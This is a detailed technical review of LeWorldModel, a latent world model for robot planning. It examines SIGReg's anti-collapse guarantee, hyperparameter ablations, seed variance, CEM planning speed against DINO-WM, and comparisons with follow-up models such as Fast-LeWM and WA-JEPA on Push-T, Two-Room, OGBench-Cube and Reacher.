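SIGReg penalises two clumps much more heavily once it combines many directions. Suppose the encoder sends half the images to one point in the latent space and half to the opposite point, each at a distance of √192 from the centre so that the average variance is right. In some directions the projections are close to ±1, but in others they are close to 0 or beyond ±2. Averaged over all directions, the penalty is about 47, nearly as high as for complete collapse.

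These numbers also show why minimizing the total loss discourages collapse. With λ = 0.1, a completely collapsed model has a prediction loss of 0 and a SIGReg term of 5.2. A model whose embeddings have the right distribution but which always guesses the average embedding has a prediction loss of about 1 and a SIGReg term of about 0.1. Its total loss is much lower than the collapsed model's, and any real ability to predict lowers it further.

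The comparison depends on the factor N in the statistic. LeJEPA and the library code include it, but the formula in the appendix of *LeWorldModel* omits it. With λ still at 0.1, that formula would give a collapsed batch a SIGReg term of only 0.04. Collapse would then produce a lower total loss whenever the prediction loss stayed above roughly that level.

The same arithmetic applies to gradual shrinking. Dividing all embeddings by ten raises the SIGReg term from about 0.1 to 5, which far outweighs the reduction in prediction loss. SIGReg can't correct an exact collapse to zero, because its gradient is also zero when all the embeddings are zero. This is harmless in practice, since a randomly initialised encoder gives different images at least slightly different embeddings, which the penalty then pushes apart.

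Singh saw no collapse in any of four training runs on Two-Room, including runs where the predictor did not learn properly. In the two runs Singh reports figures for, the average standard deviation of the embeddings stayed between 0.80 and 1.04 throughout.

### What the guarantee covers

*LeWorldModel* credits the method with "provable anti-collapse guarantees". The mathematical statement behind this is short:

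SIGReg(Z) → 0 if and only if the distribution of Z → N(0, I)

N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions. The statement holds in the limit of infinitely many directions and applies to the distribution the embeddings are drawn from, not to a batch of 128. A collapsed encoder's distribution is very different from N(0, I), so its penalty can't approach zero. This result is a theorem, and none of the moving-average methods in the previous section has an equally direct one.

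Training never reaches the limit, because it minimises the sum of two terms and uses a finite number of directions. In the curves for Push-T, the SIGReg term drops sharply early on and then levels off. Balestriero and LeCun bound the error that remains when the test is satisfied on M fixed directions. The bound shrinks in proportion to M^(−2α/(d−1)), where α measures how smooth the distribution is. For d = 192 and M = 1,024, this factor is 0.93 if α is 1, which is almost no improvement, and it falls to about 0.001 only if α is near 95. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the embeddings of neural networks are smooth enough and that redrawing the directions deals with the remaining error, though their evidence for the second claim is experimental.

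Batch size is a more serious limit. A batch of 128 points can't fill 192 dimensions, since it always fits into a flat subspace of at most 128 dimensions. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested how much this matters. They generated batches of 256 embeddings with 64 numbers each, confined them to 48 or 32 dimensions, and adjusted the points to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted all the 48-dimensional batches as Gaussian, and they had lower SIGReg scores than any real Gaussian sample. It also accepted 90% of the 32-dimensional batches.

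Their explanation starts from the variance of the projections. If embeddings fill only r of d dimensions but have the right total variance, the variance along a random direction is 1 on average but differs between directions. The size of this variation is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). But the measured variance of N truly normal points also fluctuates, by about 2/N. SIGReg can detect the unused dimensions only when the variation between directions is clearly larger than this sampling noise. Adding directions doesn't help, because neither quantity depends on their number, but a larger batch does, because it reduces the noise. For LeWM's values, d = 192 and N = 128, the two quantities are equal when r is about 76. By this rough measure, a LeWM encoder could leave more than half of its dimensions empty before the penalty had much chance of detecting it.

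Das and Chaudhari studied LeJEPA image models, not LeWM, but Singh's measurements on Two-Room fit the pattern. Singh computed the effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the embeddings use. It was 67.8 out of 192 in the best model and 18.6 in an earlier one, although the average spread was close to 1 in both. Partial collapse isn't necessarily harmful. Two numbers are enough to specify the dot's position in Two-Room, and a linear probe recovered it almost perfectly from either model.

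SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of the embeddings but not which image gets which embedding, so even a perfect Gaussian wouldn't determine what the embeddings contain. If a well-trained model's embeddings were randomly reassigned to images, their distribution would be unchanged, but an image's embedding would no longer contain anything about that image. For the same reason, no single number in the embedding has a fixed meaning. Achituve and colleagues point out that SIGReg treats all coordinates alike, so the information needed for prediction can be spread across all 192.

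Only the prediction loss connects the embeddings to events in the scene. An encoder could still satisfy both loss terms by recording a fixed background and ignoring the block, just as earlier JEPAs ignored the moving dot. LeWM shows a trace of this tendency early in training. In *LeWorldModel*, a separate decoder was trained to turn embeddings back into images, and the first images showed mainly the slowly changing features of the scene. The other features appeared later.

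Even when regularisation prevents collapse, the missing information may never appear, particularly in scenes with fast motion. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) report this failure in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* and call it "physical representation laziness".

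## How sensitive is the training to its settings?

SIGReg prevents collapse only if its weight λ is large enough, but interferes with prediction if λ is too large. *LeWorldModel* calls λ the "only effective hyperparameter", meaning the only setting that needs tuning. The paper's ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to see how much it matters, only partly support this claim.

All the ablations use Push-T. The team trained the default model three times with different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the initial parameters. Each model then attempted the same 50 episodes, so one episode is worth 2 percentage points. The paper states this design only for the default settings, but other results fit it. For example, runs of 62%, 66% and 72% would give exactly the published result for a dropout rate of 0.5. The table shows the mean and standard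 deviation across runs.

| Version of LeWM | Success on Push-T (%) |
|---|---|
| Default: dropout 0.1, small predictor, Vision Transformer encoder | 96.0 ± 2.8 |
| No dropout | 78.0 ± 6.5 |
| Dropout 0.2 | 85.3 ± 5.7 |
| Dropout 0.5 | 66.7 ± 4.1 |
| Tiny predictor | 80.7 ± 6.5 |
| Base (larger) predictor | 86.7 ± 3.1 |
| Added reconstruction loss | 86.0 ± 7.5 |
| ResNet-18 encoder | 94.0 ± 3.3 |

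### Settings of the regulariser

Success stays above 80% for λ from 0.01 to 0.2, a twentyfold range. It peaks near λ = 0.09 and falls sharply at 0.5, where the team says SIGReg outweighs the prediction loss.

The penalties in the previous section help explain why such a small λ is enough. At λ = 0.01, complete collapse adds 0.52 to the loss, so a model with well-spread embeddings has a lower total loss than a collapsed one once its prediction loss falls below about 0.5, half the loss from always guessing the average embedding. Losing a few dimensions adds much less, so a small λ may not prevent it.

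However, the 80% threshold is well below the default model's 96% and only slightly above PLDM's 78%, so a poor choice of λ within the "robust" range could erase most of LeWM's lead over PLDM.

The best λ may also depend on the task. In *Temporally Centered SIGReg Improves LeWorldModel Representations for Robot Policy Learning*, Liu, Suo and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM on recordings of ten long robot-arm tasks. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its output to imitate the recorded actions. The success rate was 43.4% at λ = 0.005, 50.3% at 0.01, 49.5% at 0.03, 47.1% at 0.06 and 44.7% at 0.09. The best value was a ninth of the default, but the standard deviation across three training runs was as high as 6.8 points, so the exact peak is uncertain.

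The number of random directions in SIGReg and the number of points used to approximate the Epps–Pulley integral hardly affect success on Push-T. This is unsurprising, because SIGReg draws new directions at every step, which cover the space over time, and the integrand is smooth enough for a few points to capture it.

The length of the embedding matters more. Success drops when the embedding has fewer than about 184 numbers and levels off above that. The default of 192 is only just above the threshold. It is puzzling that the model needs so many, since five numbers are enough to specify the positions of the dot and the block and the block's angle. The team doesn't explain why. The model may need the extra room to arrange the information in a way that makes prediction easy, but no experiment tests this.

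The ablations don't vary the batch size, although it determines how well SIGReg can detect unused dimensions. It also seems to affect training in practice. *Fast LeWorldModel*, which uses the same regulariser, reduced the batch from 128 clips to 32 on OGBench-Cube because training then converged faster and more stably.

### How many trials does tuning take?

The team's estimate of about log n trials for n candidate values of λ relies on bisection, which ordinarily finds the point where a quantity changes sign. Finding the best λ instead requires comparing success at two values and discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one. An efficient version of this search finds the best of 20 candidates in six trials.

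The search works only if success rises to a single peak and then falls. If there were two peaks, it could discard the part of the range that contains the higher one. The published curve for Push-T has a single peak, as does the one from Liu and colleagues, though noise could hide a smaller second peak in either.

Each comparison also has to be reliable enough to show which value is better. Near the top of the curve, the differences between values are smaller than the variation between training runs, so a search with one run per value would often discard the wrong side of the range. That matters little on a flat peak, where neighbouring values do almost equally well. A user who wants the best λ rather than a good one would have to repeat runs.

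Every trial requires a full training run and a planning test. The total loss can't replace the planning test because changing λ changes how the loss is calculated. The prediction loss can't replace it either, because a small λ can lower that loss by letting the embeddings shrink.

The same assumption would also make PLDM easier to tune. If each of its six weights had a single best value that didn't depend on the others, a user could tune them one at a time in about 6 log n trials. The team's figure of n⁶ trials for PLDM applies only if the weights interact so strongly that every combination needs testing. They probably do interact to some extent, since some of PLDM's terms work against each other. But LeWM's λ could also interact with dropout or predictor size, and the published ablations wouldn't reveal this because they change only one setting at a time.

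### Dropout and predictor size

Dropout randomly sets some of the values inside a network to zero during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. LeWM uses it in the predictor at a rate of 0.1, or 10%. Without it, average success falls from 96% to 78%, the same as PLDM's. Doubling the rate to 0.2 lowers success by about 11 points. Success stays above 80% when λ is doubled from 0.1 to 0.2.

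The team's explanation is that moderate dropout helps the predictor generalise. Another possibility is that training with dropout's internal noise makes the predictor more tolerant of its own errors, which it first receives as input in a rollout.

If that were the main reason, training directly on rollouts should help too. *Fast LeWorldModel* reports an experiment in which LeWM was trained to predict several steps in a row from its own output, with the loss covering every step. Success fell from 96% to 90% on Push-T and from 74% to 58% on OGBench-Cube. This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because training through a chain of predictions can cause other problems.

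The same researchers tried to avoid the chain by making LeWM predict the result of 25 actions in one jump instead of five. Success on Push-T fell to 80%, and the average over the four tasks fell from 85.8% to 71.0%. The length of the action block therefore matters too, at least for a change this large.

The mid-sized predictor performs best. The tiny version scores about 15 points lower, and the larger base version about 9 points lower. The tiny version may be too small to represent how the block moves. The team attributes the base version's lower score to a trade-off between capacity and stable optimisation. A larger network might need more dropout or a different learning rate, so the result doesn't show that larger predictors are worse in general.

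The type of encoder matters much less. ResNet-18, an older design based on convolutions, reaches 94%, a difference of one episode in 50.

Yang reasonably concludes in *Close Read* that "one hyperparameter" describes the loss and not the whole effort of tuning. The loss has a single weight, λ, but the broader claim that only λ needs tuning conflicts with the paper's results, because a poor choice of dropout or predictor size can hurt performance as much as a poor choice of λ.

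Every neural network, including PLDM, has settings such as size and dropout, so having them is not a particular weakness of LeWM. LeWM's settings also seem to transfer reasonably well, since the team used nearly the same configuration for all four tasks. One exception is the number of past embeddings the predictor receives, which is three in Push-T and OGBench-Cube and one in Two-Room. A new user can therefore start from the published values, although Singh found that the released configuration files omit several settings that training needs.

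Some of LeWM's lead over PLDM might come from a better-tuned predictor instead of a better loss. LeWM's results with and without dropout in its predictor differ by 18 points, and the paper describes a search over PLDM's loss weights but not over its predictor.

### Training curves

On Push-T, both of LeWM's loss terms fall smoothly, while several of PLDM's are noisy and rise at times. The team takes this as evidence that a two-term loss makes training more stable.

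Smooth curves make a failing run easier to spot, but a term in a weighted sum can rise while training goes well. PLDM's temporal similarity term is zero when all embeddings are identical, so it has to rise as the encoder learns to tell successive images apart. The curves show that PLDM's training is harder to follow, but they don't show that it fails more often.

LeWM's loss curves can also be misleading. In three of Singh's four runs on Two-Room, the loss on held-out data made training look like a failure, although the training loss was flat or falling. The cause was batch normalisation, which uses the current batch's statistics during training but stored averages during testing. When the stored variance was far too small, dividing by it magnified the output and inflated the held-out loss up to 300-fold. Singh found that the team's released model does not have this problem.

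### What three training runs can show

The team also trained DINO-WM and PLDM with three seeds and tested them on the same 50 episodes. LeWM scored 96.0 ± 2.8, DINO-WM 92.0 ± 1.6 and PLDM 78.0 ± 5.0. The paper cites LeWM's small spread as evidence that its training is stable and reproducible, and notes that PLDM varies more.

Three runs are enough to show that LeWM beats PLDM on these episodes, but too few to estimate the margin precisely. A standard t-test gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 30 points. LeWM's 4-point lead over DINO-WM could easily be due to chance.

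The spreads are even less certain. If LeWM and PLDM were equally stable, three runs of each would still show a difference in spread this large about half the time. PLDM's scores should also vary more because its success rate is further from 100%. If each episode succeeded independently at the measured rate, the standard deviation over 50 episodes would be 5.9 points for PLDM (78% success) and 2.8 points for LeWM (96%). The published values are close to these, so they are not clear evidence that PLDM's training is less stable.

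The ablations are better evidence of LeWM's stability. If each version in the table had three runs, the team trained 24 models with quite different settings, and the averages and spreads rule out a score near zero for any of them. Some settings made the model worse, but none made it collapse completely.

All three models were tested on the same 50 episodes, so repeating the training doesn't remove luck in the choice of episodes. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) measured the effect of that choice in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* by testing the released Push-T model on ten sets of 50 episodes. Its success rate averaged 86.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between sets, so the rate on a single set can easily be 5 points too high or too low.

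The original evaluation episodes may have been easier than average. *Fast LeWorldModel* first used the same evaluation seed as the LeWM paper, then repeated the tests with seven seeds. Averaged over the four tasks, LeWM fell from the published 85.8% to 81.2%, and the new paper's own model fell from 90.5% to 85.7%. The similar drops suggest that the episodes were responsible.

Other tests of the released model on Push-T were also below 96%, with 89.3% in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) and 92.4% in *LeWAM* (2026). For *Delta-JEPA* (2026), researchers retrained LeWM and tested it on 500 episodes with three seeds, and Oberweger and colleagues report a result of 84.5%. With 500 episodes, the standard error is only about 1.6 points, so unlucky episodes are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though differences in training might.

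Selection may also have raised the original score. The team doesn't report which episodes it used to choose the dropout rate and predictor size. If they were the same 50, part of the winning configuration's lead would come from suiting those episodes. The ablation scores are therefore more useful for spotting large effects, such as that of removing dropout, than for ranking settings a few points apart.

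## How does it plan, and why is that 48 times faster than DINO-WM?

The success rates in the previous section depend on both the trained model and the search program. The search has no learned parameters, and the model's parameters stay fixed during the search. The 48-fold speed-up over DINO-WM is in the time this search takes to produce one plan.

### One plan on Push-T

Suppose the T-shaped block is on the left in the current image, and further right and slightly turned in the goal image. The encoder turns the current image into an embedding, z₁, and the goal image into another, z_g. The search program then draws 300 random action sequences. Each sequence contains five blocks of five actions, and an action in Push-T is two numbers, so a sequence is a list of 50 numbers.

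The predictor turns every sequence into a rollout of five embeddings. It starts from z₁ alone, and from the second step onwards it also receives its own earlier predictions. The last embedding, ẑ_H, represents the scene 25 time steps ahead. H is the planning horizon, here five predictions. The search scores each sequence by the squared distance between this last embedding and the goal:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

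To compute this cost, the program subtracts one list of 192 numbers from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. A plan predicted to reach the goal exactly has a cost of 0. If the embeddings exactly followed SIGReg's target Gaussian distribution, the squared distance between those of two unrelated images would average 384. Only the last predicted state affects the cost, so a sequence that takes a detour has the same cost as a direct one if both end in the same predicted state.

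*WA-JEPA* (An, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states that a Push-T attempt succeeds if the combined position error of the dot and the block is below 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20 degrees of the goal. The planner has no access to these quantities, so it succeeds only if small distances in latent space correspond to small errors in position and angle.

### Improving the plan by resampling

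None of the 300 random sequences is likely to be good, so the search improves on them in rounds, using the cross-entropy method (CEM). In the first round, each of the 50 numbers in a sequence is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each round keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, called elites, and computes the mean and variance of each number across these elites. The next round draws 300 new sequences from normal distributions with those means and variances. After the last round, the means become the plan.

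Suppose, for example, that the planner is searching for a single number and the best value is 1.5. The first 300 draws are centred on 0. About a tenth of them fall between 1.1 and 1.9, and those become the elites. Their mean is about 1.4 and their standard deviation about 0.2, so nearly all the draws in the second round are close to 1.5.

Progress is slower with 50 numbers because the cost depends on all of them at once. An elite sequence may combine a good third push with a poor fourth one, so in any single number the elites are on average only slightly better than the rest.

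On Push-T, the search runs for up to 30 rounds:

300 sequences × 30 rounds = 9,000 rollouts

9,000 rollouts × 5 predictions = 45,000 predictions

The other three tasks use 10 rounds, for a total of 3,000 rollouts and 15,000 predictions. The GPU processes all 300 candidates in a round together, so a Push-T plan requires 150 sequential passes through the predictor.

*LeWorldModel* notes that CEM may settle on a plan that isn't the best, and that it works less well as the number of action values grows. Averaging the elites can also produce a bad plan. If the dot could reach the far side of the block by going round either end, the elites might include both routes, and their mean would run straight into the block.

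The LeWM team took its search settings from DINO-WM. An and colleagues tested whether LeWM needs that much search by running the released models with fewer rounds and fewer candidates, on 50 episodes per task with the goal 25 steps ahead.

| Candidates per round | Rounds | Success on Push-T | Success in Two-Room | Success on OGBench-Cube | Time per Push-T plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 14% | 68% | 42% | 0.04 s |
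| 30 | 3 | 50% | 76% | 62% | 0.07 s |
| 100 | 3 | 58% | 82% | 72% | 0.07 s |
| 300 | 3 | 58% | 84% | 68% | 0.11 s |
| 300 | 10 | 94% | 90% | 72% | 0.35 s |
| 300 | 30 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 1.05 s |

On Push-T, ten rounds worked as well as 30 and took a third of the time, so LeWM's published planning time probably includes 20 unnecessary rounds. On OGBench-Cube, success reached 72% with 100 candidates and three rounds, and ten times as many rollouts didn't raise it. The remaining failures are probably not caused by too little search.

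### Looking again after 25 actions

After the search, the agent carries out the plan, the encoder receives a new image and the search starts again. This cycle is called model predictive control (MPC). Many MPC systems replan after executing only the first part of a plan, but a LeWM agent executes all 25 actions first. A Push-T test allows 50 actions, enough for two plans, so the second can correct errors in the first. A Two-Room test allows 150 actions, enough for six plans. The agent needs several because the goal is 100 steps away and each plan covers only 25.

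The agent doesn't use new observations between plans. If the block slips during the third action, the agent still carries out the remaining 22 as planned. Replanning after every five actions would correct such errors sooner but take five times as many searches.

It might also require a different cost function. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied models of LeWM's type with agents that execute only the first part of each plan. They found that scoring the predicted state at the end of the full horizon can be misleading, because the agent replans before it gets there. For example, the lowest-cost plan might leave the block alone for five actions and push it only later. The agent would carry out the five idle actions, replan and perhaps idle again. On Push-T and Two-Room, they fixed the problem by scoring the predicted state after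 the last action the agent executes.

### Where the factor of 48 comes from

The LeWM team averaged planning times over 50 runs on a single NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU. LeWM took 0.98 seconds per plan and DINO-WM took 47 seconds, so LeWM was 48 times faster. The speed-up appears as 47 times in some press coverage, probably because the *LeWorldModel* project page rounds LeWM's time to about one second.

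LeWM plans faster mainly because it represents each frame with one vector, while DINO-WM uses roughly 200. A transformer does some computation for each vector and also compares the vectors with one another. With three frames as input, LeWM's predictor handles three vectors, while DINO-WM's handles about 600. DINO-WM's predictor is also roughly twice as large.

For one Push-T plan, An and colleagues counted about 2.7 trillion operations for LeWM and about 1,113 trillion for DINO-WM, roughly 400 times as many. Most of the difference would come from DINO-WM being twice the size and using 200 times as many vectors.

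The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in arithmetic, probably because LeWM's computations are too small to keep the GPU busy. A GPU is efficient when it can work on many numbers at once. In the search tests above, searching 100 candidates took no longer than searching 30, so the GPU had spare capacity.

LeWM's released code also unnecessarily re-encodes the same current and goal images in every round, whereas DINO-WM encodes them once per plan. When An and colleagues stored LeWM's two embeddings and reused them, the time for a Push-T plan fell from 1.05 to 0.78 seconds.

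The ratio depends on the hardware and the code. An and colleagues used an NVIDIA A40, an older GPU, and measured 98.9 seconds for DINO-WM and 1.05 seconds for LeWM, a ratio of 94. DINO-WM took about twice as long as on the L40S, while LeWM's time hardly changed. We would expect this if arithmetic limits DINO-WM's speed and fixed overheads limit LeWM's, although software differences could also contribute.

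SIGReg does not directly make planning faster, because the planner never computes it. PLDM, which has a compact embedding but no SIGReg, plans about as fast as LeWM. SIGReg contributes indirectly by offering a simpler way to train an encoder that fits a scene into one vector.

The predictor does nearly all the computation when DINO-WM plans. DINOv2 is a large encoder, but it processes only two images per plan, so its size isn't why planning is slow. A model with a frozen DINOv2 could plan quickly if it condensed the patch vectors before making predictions. An and colleagues' model does this, with eight vectors per frame.

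### What happens when both get the same amount of computation?

In the 48-fold comparison, both models run the same kind of search, but DINO-WM uses far more computation. Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU*, an Italian press article, wrongly says the comparison gives both models equal computing budgets. With equal budgets, the large difference would be in success rate rather than planning time.

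LeWorldModel also reports that comparison, with both models given the same number of arithmetic operations. On Push-T, LeWM succeeded in 90% of tests and DINO-WM in 13%. On OGBench-Cube, the rates were 74% and 48%, although DINO-WM outperforms LeWM there when it can run its full search.

The team doesn't give the size of the compute budget in its description of the planning setup, or explain how it cut the search to fit. By An and colleagues' operation counts, a full LeWM plan on Push-T uses as much arithmetic as about 22 DINO-WM rollouts. DINO-WM usually runs 9,000 rollouts per plan, and 22 are too few for even one round with 300 candidates.

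So the 13% mostly reflects a planner that does almost no search. LeWM did about as badly, at 14%, when An and colleagues tested it with a single round. The equal-compute result is a good reason for someone with a small computer to choose LeWM, but it does little to show that LeWM predicts the block's movement more accurately.

### Following the slope instead of sampling

CEM treats the model as a black box that turns actions into costs. Because the predictor is a neural network, a program can also calculate how the cost would change if any of the 50 numbers changed slightly. A gradient-based solver uses this calculation to adjust the actions by gradient descent, the same method that adjusts the network's parameters during training.

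LeWorldModel tests three such solvers on Push-T. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes larger steps where the slope is steeper. RMSProp adjusts the step size for each number based on how steep its recent slopes were. Adam does the same and also builds up momentum from earlier steps.

| Solver | LeWM success on Push-T (%) | PLDM success on Push-T (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 96.0 ± 2.8 | 78.0 ± 5.0 |
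| Adam | 84.0 ± 7.1 | 80.0 ± 3.3 |
| RMSProp | 67.3 ± 2.5 | 49.3 ± 8.3 |
| SGD | 26.0 ± 4.3 | 4.7 ± 0.1 |

CEM is clearly the best choice for LeWM. The paper doesn't explain why, but gradients should be less useful in Push-T because slightly changing the dot's movement while it is away from the block doesn't move the block. The gradient therefore gives little indication of how to move the block, whereas CEM's sampling can find a useful contact by chance. The large gap between SGD and Adam also suggests that the gradient is much larger for some action values than for others.

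The comparison covers only success rates. A gradient solver might need fewer predictions than CEM, but the team reports neither running times nor step counts, so it is unclear whether Adam reaches its 84% with less computation.

LeWM's advantage over PLDM on Push-T depends heavily on the use of CEM, which complicates the comparison in the previous section. LeWM leads by 18 points with CEM but by only 4 with Adam, which is within the variation between training runs. PLDM does about equally well with either solver, so the lead shrinks mainly because LeWM does worse with Adam.

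### Is one second fast enough for a robot?

LeWorldModel describes its planning time as narrowing the gap to real-time control. Agenda Digitale makes the stronger claim that cutting planning time from 47 seconds to less than one turns an unusable planner into a usable one for a robot arm or a self-driving car.

Whether one second of planning is fast enough depends first on how long the 25 actions last. A robot that carries out ten actions per second needs 2.5 seconds for them, so it would spend a little over a quarter of its time waiting for plans. At 25 actions per second, planning takes as long as acting. At 50, the robot would act for half a second and then wait one second for the next plan. Waiting does no harm in simulation, because the simulated world stops while the search runs, but on a real table the block might still be sliding.

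A robot could compute its next plan while it carries out the current one. It would then have to start the search from a predicted state instead of a fresh image, and any error in that prediction would carry over into the new plan.

Reaction time is a harder problem, because an agent that looks only once every 25 actions can't respond to anything that happens in between. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres during the one-second search and would cover more before the plan ended.

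LeWM can plan in less than 0.98 seconds. In An and colleagues' tests, it took 0.27 seconds per plan in Two-Room and on OGBench-Cube, using ten rounds and stored embeddings. That would allow nearly four plans per second on a data-centre GPU, which may be enough for slow manipulation such as pushing a block. It is still too slow for a robot that has to catch something or keep its balance, and a processor small enough to fit in a robot would take longer.

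A later paper, *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026), introduced a benchmark that tests planners with execution deadlines and deliberately delayed responses. Its own planner makes a rough plan towards the goal, searches around it and directly predicts the outcome of each complete candidate plan. It succeeded in 87.7% of the deadline tests and averaged 96.5% on LeWM's four standard tasks.

### Predicting the end without the steps between

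A Push-T plan takes 150 passes through the predictor, because each of the 30 rounds of CEM uses a five-step rollout. The rounds must run in sequence because each depends on the one before. The steps within a rollout must also run in sequence, because each prediction needs the previous one as input. *Fast LeWorldModel* removes this second dependence.

Its model, Fast-LeWM, predicts every future embedding directly from the current one:

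ẑₜ₊ₖ = G(zₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁) for k = 1 to 5

Here each a is a block of five actions, and G is the whole prediction network. A small transformer reads the blocks in order and produces one summary for the first block, one for the first two, and so on up to all five. A mask keeps later actions from affecting earlier summaries. The transformer also receives the current embedding, since the same push has different effects depending on the object's position. A second network then turns the five summaries into five predicted embeddings in a single pass.

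During training, the loss compares all five predictions with the real embeddings. This probably explains why Fast-LeWM works, whereas LeWM became much worse when it learned only to jump 25 actions ahead. Fast-LeWM also learns what happens after 5, 10, 15 and 20 actions, so it has to learn how the effects of a sequence build up.

On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, prediction time fell from 19.7 to 4.1 seconds, and total search time fell from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds. These times are much longer than LeWM's 0.98 seconds, presumably because they cover many test episodes at once. Success rates did not fall on any of the four tasks.

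The search became only 2.1 times faster because, besides prediction, LeWM spent 14 seconds encoding images, scoring candidates and handling data. Even a predictor that took no time would have made the search just 2.4 times faster.

An optional addition to the cost uses some of the saved time to check the predictions. The model predicts the final embedding in one jump, then predicts it again by way of an intermediate state. If z̃_H is the second prediction, the cost becomes:

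C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² + β ‖ẑ_H − z̃_H‖²

The weight β determines how much a disagreement counts. CEM picks the sequences the model rates best, but some rate well only because the model's predictions for them are wrong. If the two predictions disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the extra term steers the search away from sequences where they disagree. Adding this term raised average success from 90.5% to 92.0% and increased the search time to 25.7 seconds, which is still less than LeWM's.

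### Correcting one plan instead of comparing thousands

WA-JEPA, which An and colleagues introduced in November 2026, does not use the search. It is a "world–action model", a single system that both proposes actions and predicts their results.

The system first proposes a complete plan of 25 actions. Its world model predicts the scene after each block of five, and the system subtracts each predicted scene from the goal. A small network turns these differences, together with the predicted scenes and the current plan, into corrections. The next proposal also uses the detailed predictions, which contain information that the differences leave out. After three corrections, the agent carries out the fourth proposal.

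In tests by An and colleagues, WA-JEPA made a plan in 32 milliseconds on the A40, about a thirtieth of LeWM's time on Push-T and an eleventh on Two-Room and OGBench-Cube. It used between 1.9% and 5.6% as much arithmetic as LeWM. Its success rate was 96% on Push-T and 100% on the other two tasks. These comparisons use LeWM's default search and repeated encoding. If LeWM instead runs ten rounds with stored embeddings, WA-JEPA is about eight times faster.

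An and colleagues also executed the finished model's earlier proposals, without any replanning. On Push-T, success rose from 16% for the first proposal to 52%, 68% and finally 96%. The predictions clearly help this model, but a system without them can do better than 16%. A separate version that An and colleagues trained to propose actions directly, with no predictions or corrections, reached 84%. On the two other tasks, the first proposal succeeded every time, so the corrections could not raise the success rate.

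WA-JEPA gets its speed partly by learning to propose actions from recorded behaviour, which it imitates. This makes it partly a policy, and more dependent on that behaviour than LeWM, which learns only what actions do. Imitation suits these tests because each start and goal come from the same recorded episode. WA-JEPA also receives measurements of the agent's state, such as its position, which LeWM has to infer from the image. The 96% score came from the best of 20 checkpoints saved during training; the last one scored 94%.

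*LeWAM* also combines sampling with learned proposals. Its model generates candidate actions and then scores them with its predictions, and the paper reports planning 32.3 times faster than earlier JEPAs.

One advantage of a search like LeWM's over a learned proposal is that a user can change the cost without retraining anything, for example by adding a penalty for predicted states in which the block is near the edge of the table. CEM would then look for plans that avoid the edge, even if the recorded agents ignored it. WA-JEPA's corrections come from a network trained specifically to reduce the difference between a predicted scene and a goal image, so adding such a requirement would probably mean retraining it.

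## How well does it control things, compared with DINO-WM and others?

Averaged over the four tasks, LeWM reaches the goal in 86% of tests and DINO-WM in 85%. LeWM does much better on Push-T and slightly better on Reacher, but worse on OGBench-Cube and Two-Room.

### The test

Each test takes its start and goal from the same recorded episode. The goal is 25 steps after the start and the agent may take 50 actions, except in Two-Room, where the goal is 100 steps after the start and the limit is 150 actions. One version of the *LeWorldModel* appendix also gives 25 steps and 50 actions for Two-Room, but *LeWAM* and Oberweger and colleagues both attribute the longer setting to the published result. The setting matters because random actions reach 25% of the nearer Two-Room goals and practically none of the farther ones.

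The Two-Room recordings were produced by a noisy rule that steers the dot straight to the door and then straight to its target. The Push-T recordings come from the DINO-WM team's release. Every world model trains for ten epochs on its task's recordings. Maes and colleagues found that ten epochs on Push-T were enough to match the results in the DINO-WM paper.

When Oberweger and colleagues replayed the released Push-T recordings, they found 18,685 episodes, slightly fewer than the published 20,000, and 2.34 million frames. Episodes average 125 frames, well below the average of 196 steps given in *LeWorldModel*, so a 25-step goal covers about a fifth of a typical episode. The longest Two-Room recordings have 101 frames, so a goal 100 steps ahead fits only if the test starts at the first frame of one of these recordings and uses the last frame as its goal.

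A test counts as a success as soon as the scene comes close enough to the goal, even if it later drifts away. On Push-T and Reacher, everything that moves has to match the goal. On OGBench-Cube, according to *LeCompass* (2026), the cube only has to be within 4 centimetres of its target, and the arm can be anywhere.

### The competitors

DINO-WM and PLDM plan with the same kind of search as LeWM. The original DINO-WM receives proprioception (direct measurements of the agent's own state, such as the position of the dot) as well as images. The LeWM team removed this input for the main comparison so that all three models work from images alone.

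The other three competitors are policies, which choose an action directly from the current image and the goal image, without a search. They encode both images with DINOv2, the same pretrained vision model that DINO-WM uses.

The simplest is goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC), which imitates the recordings. Its loss is the average of:

‖π(s, g) − a‖²

Here s and g are the encoded current and goal images, a is the recorded action, and π(s, g) is the action the policy outputs. GCBC trains the policy to imitate clumsy pushes as closely as good ones.

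GCIVL and GCIQL are offline reinforcement-learning methods, which try to work out which recorded actions brought the agent closer to the goal. Both learn a value V(s, g), an estimate of how promising a situation is for reaching g. In GCIVL, the training target for this value is:

r(s, g) + γV(s′, g)

The next state is s′, and the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The reward r depends only on the state and the goal, so a program can calculate it from recordings that contain no rewards. GCIQL also learns Q(s, a, g), the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g, and uses it to train V.

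Both methods penalise errors in V unevenly. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss is |τ − 1(u < 0)|·u², where 1(u < 0) equals 1 for negative u and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low is penalised nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The estimates therefore lean towards the best outcomes in the recordings rather than the average.

The policy then imitates the recordings, but it gives each action a weight of exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage:

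A = r(s, g) + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g)

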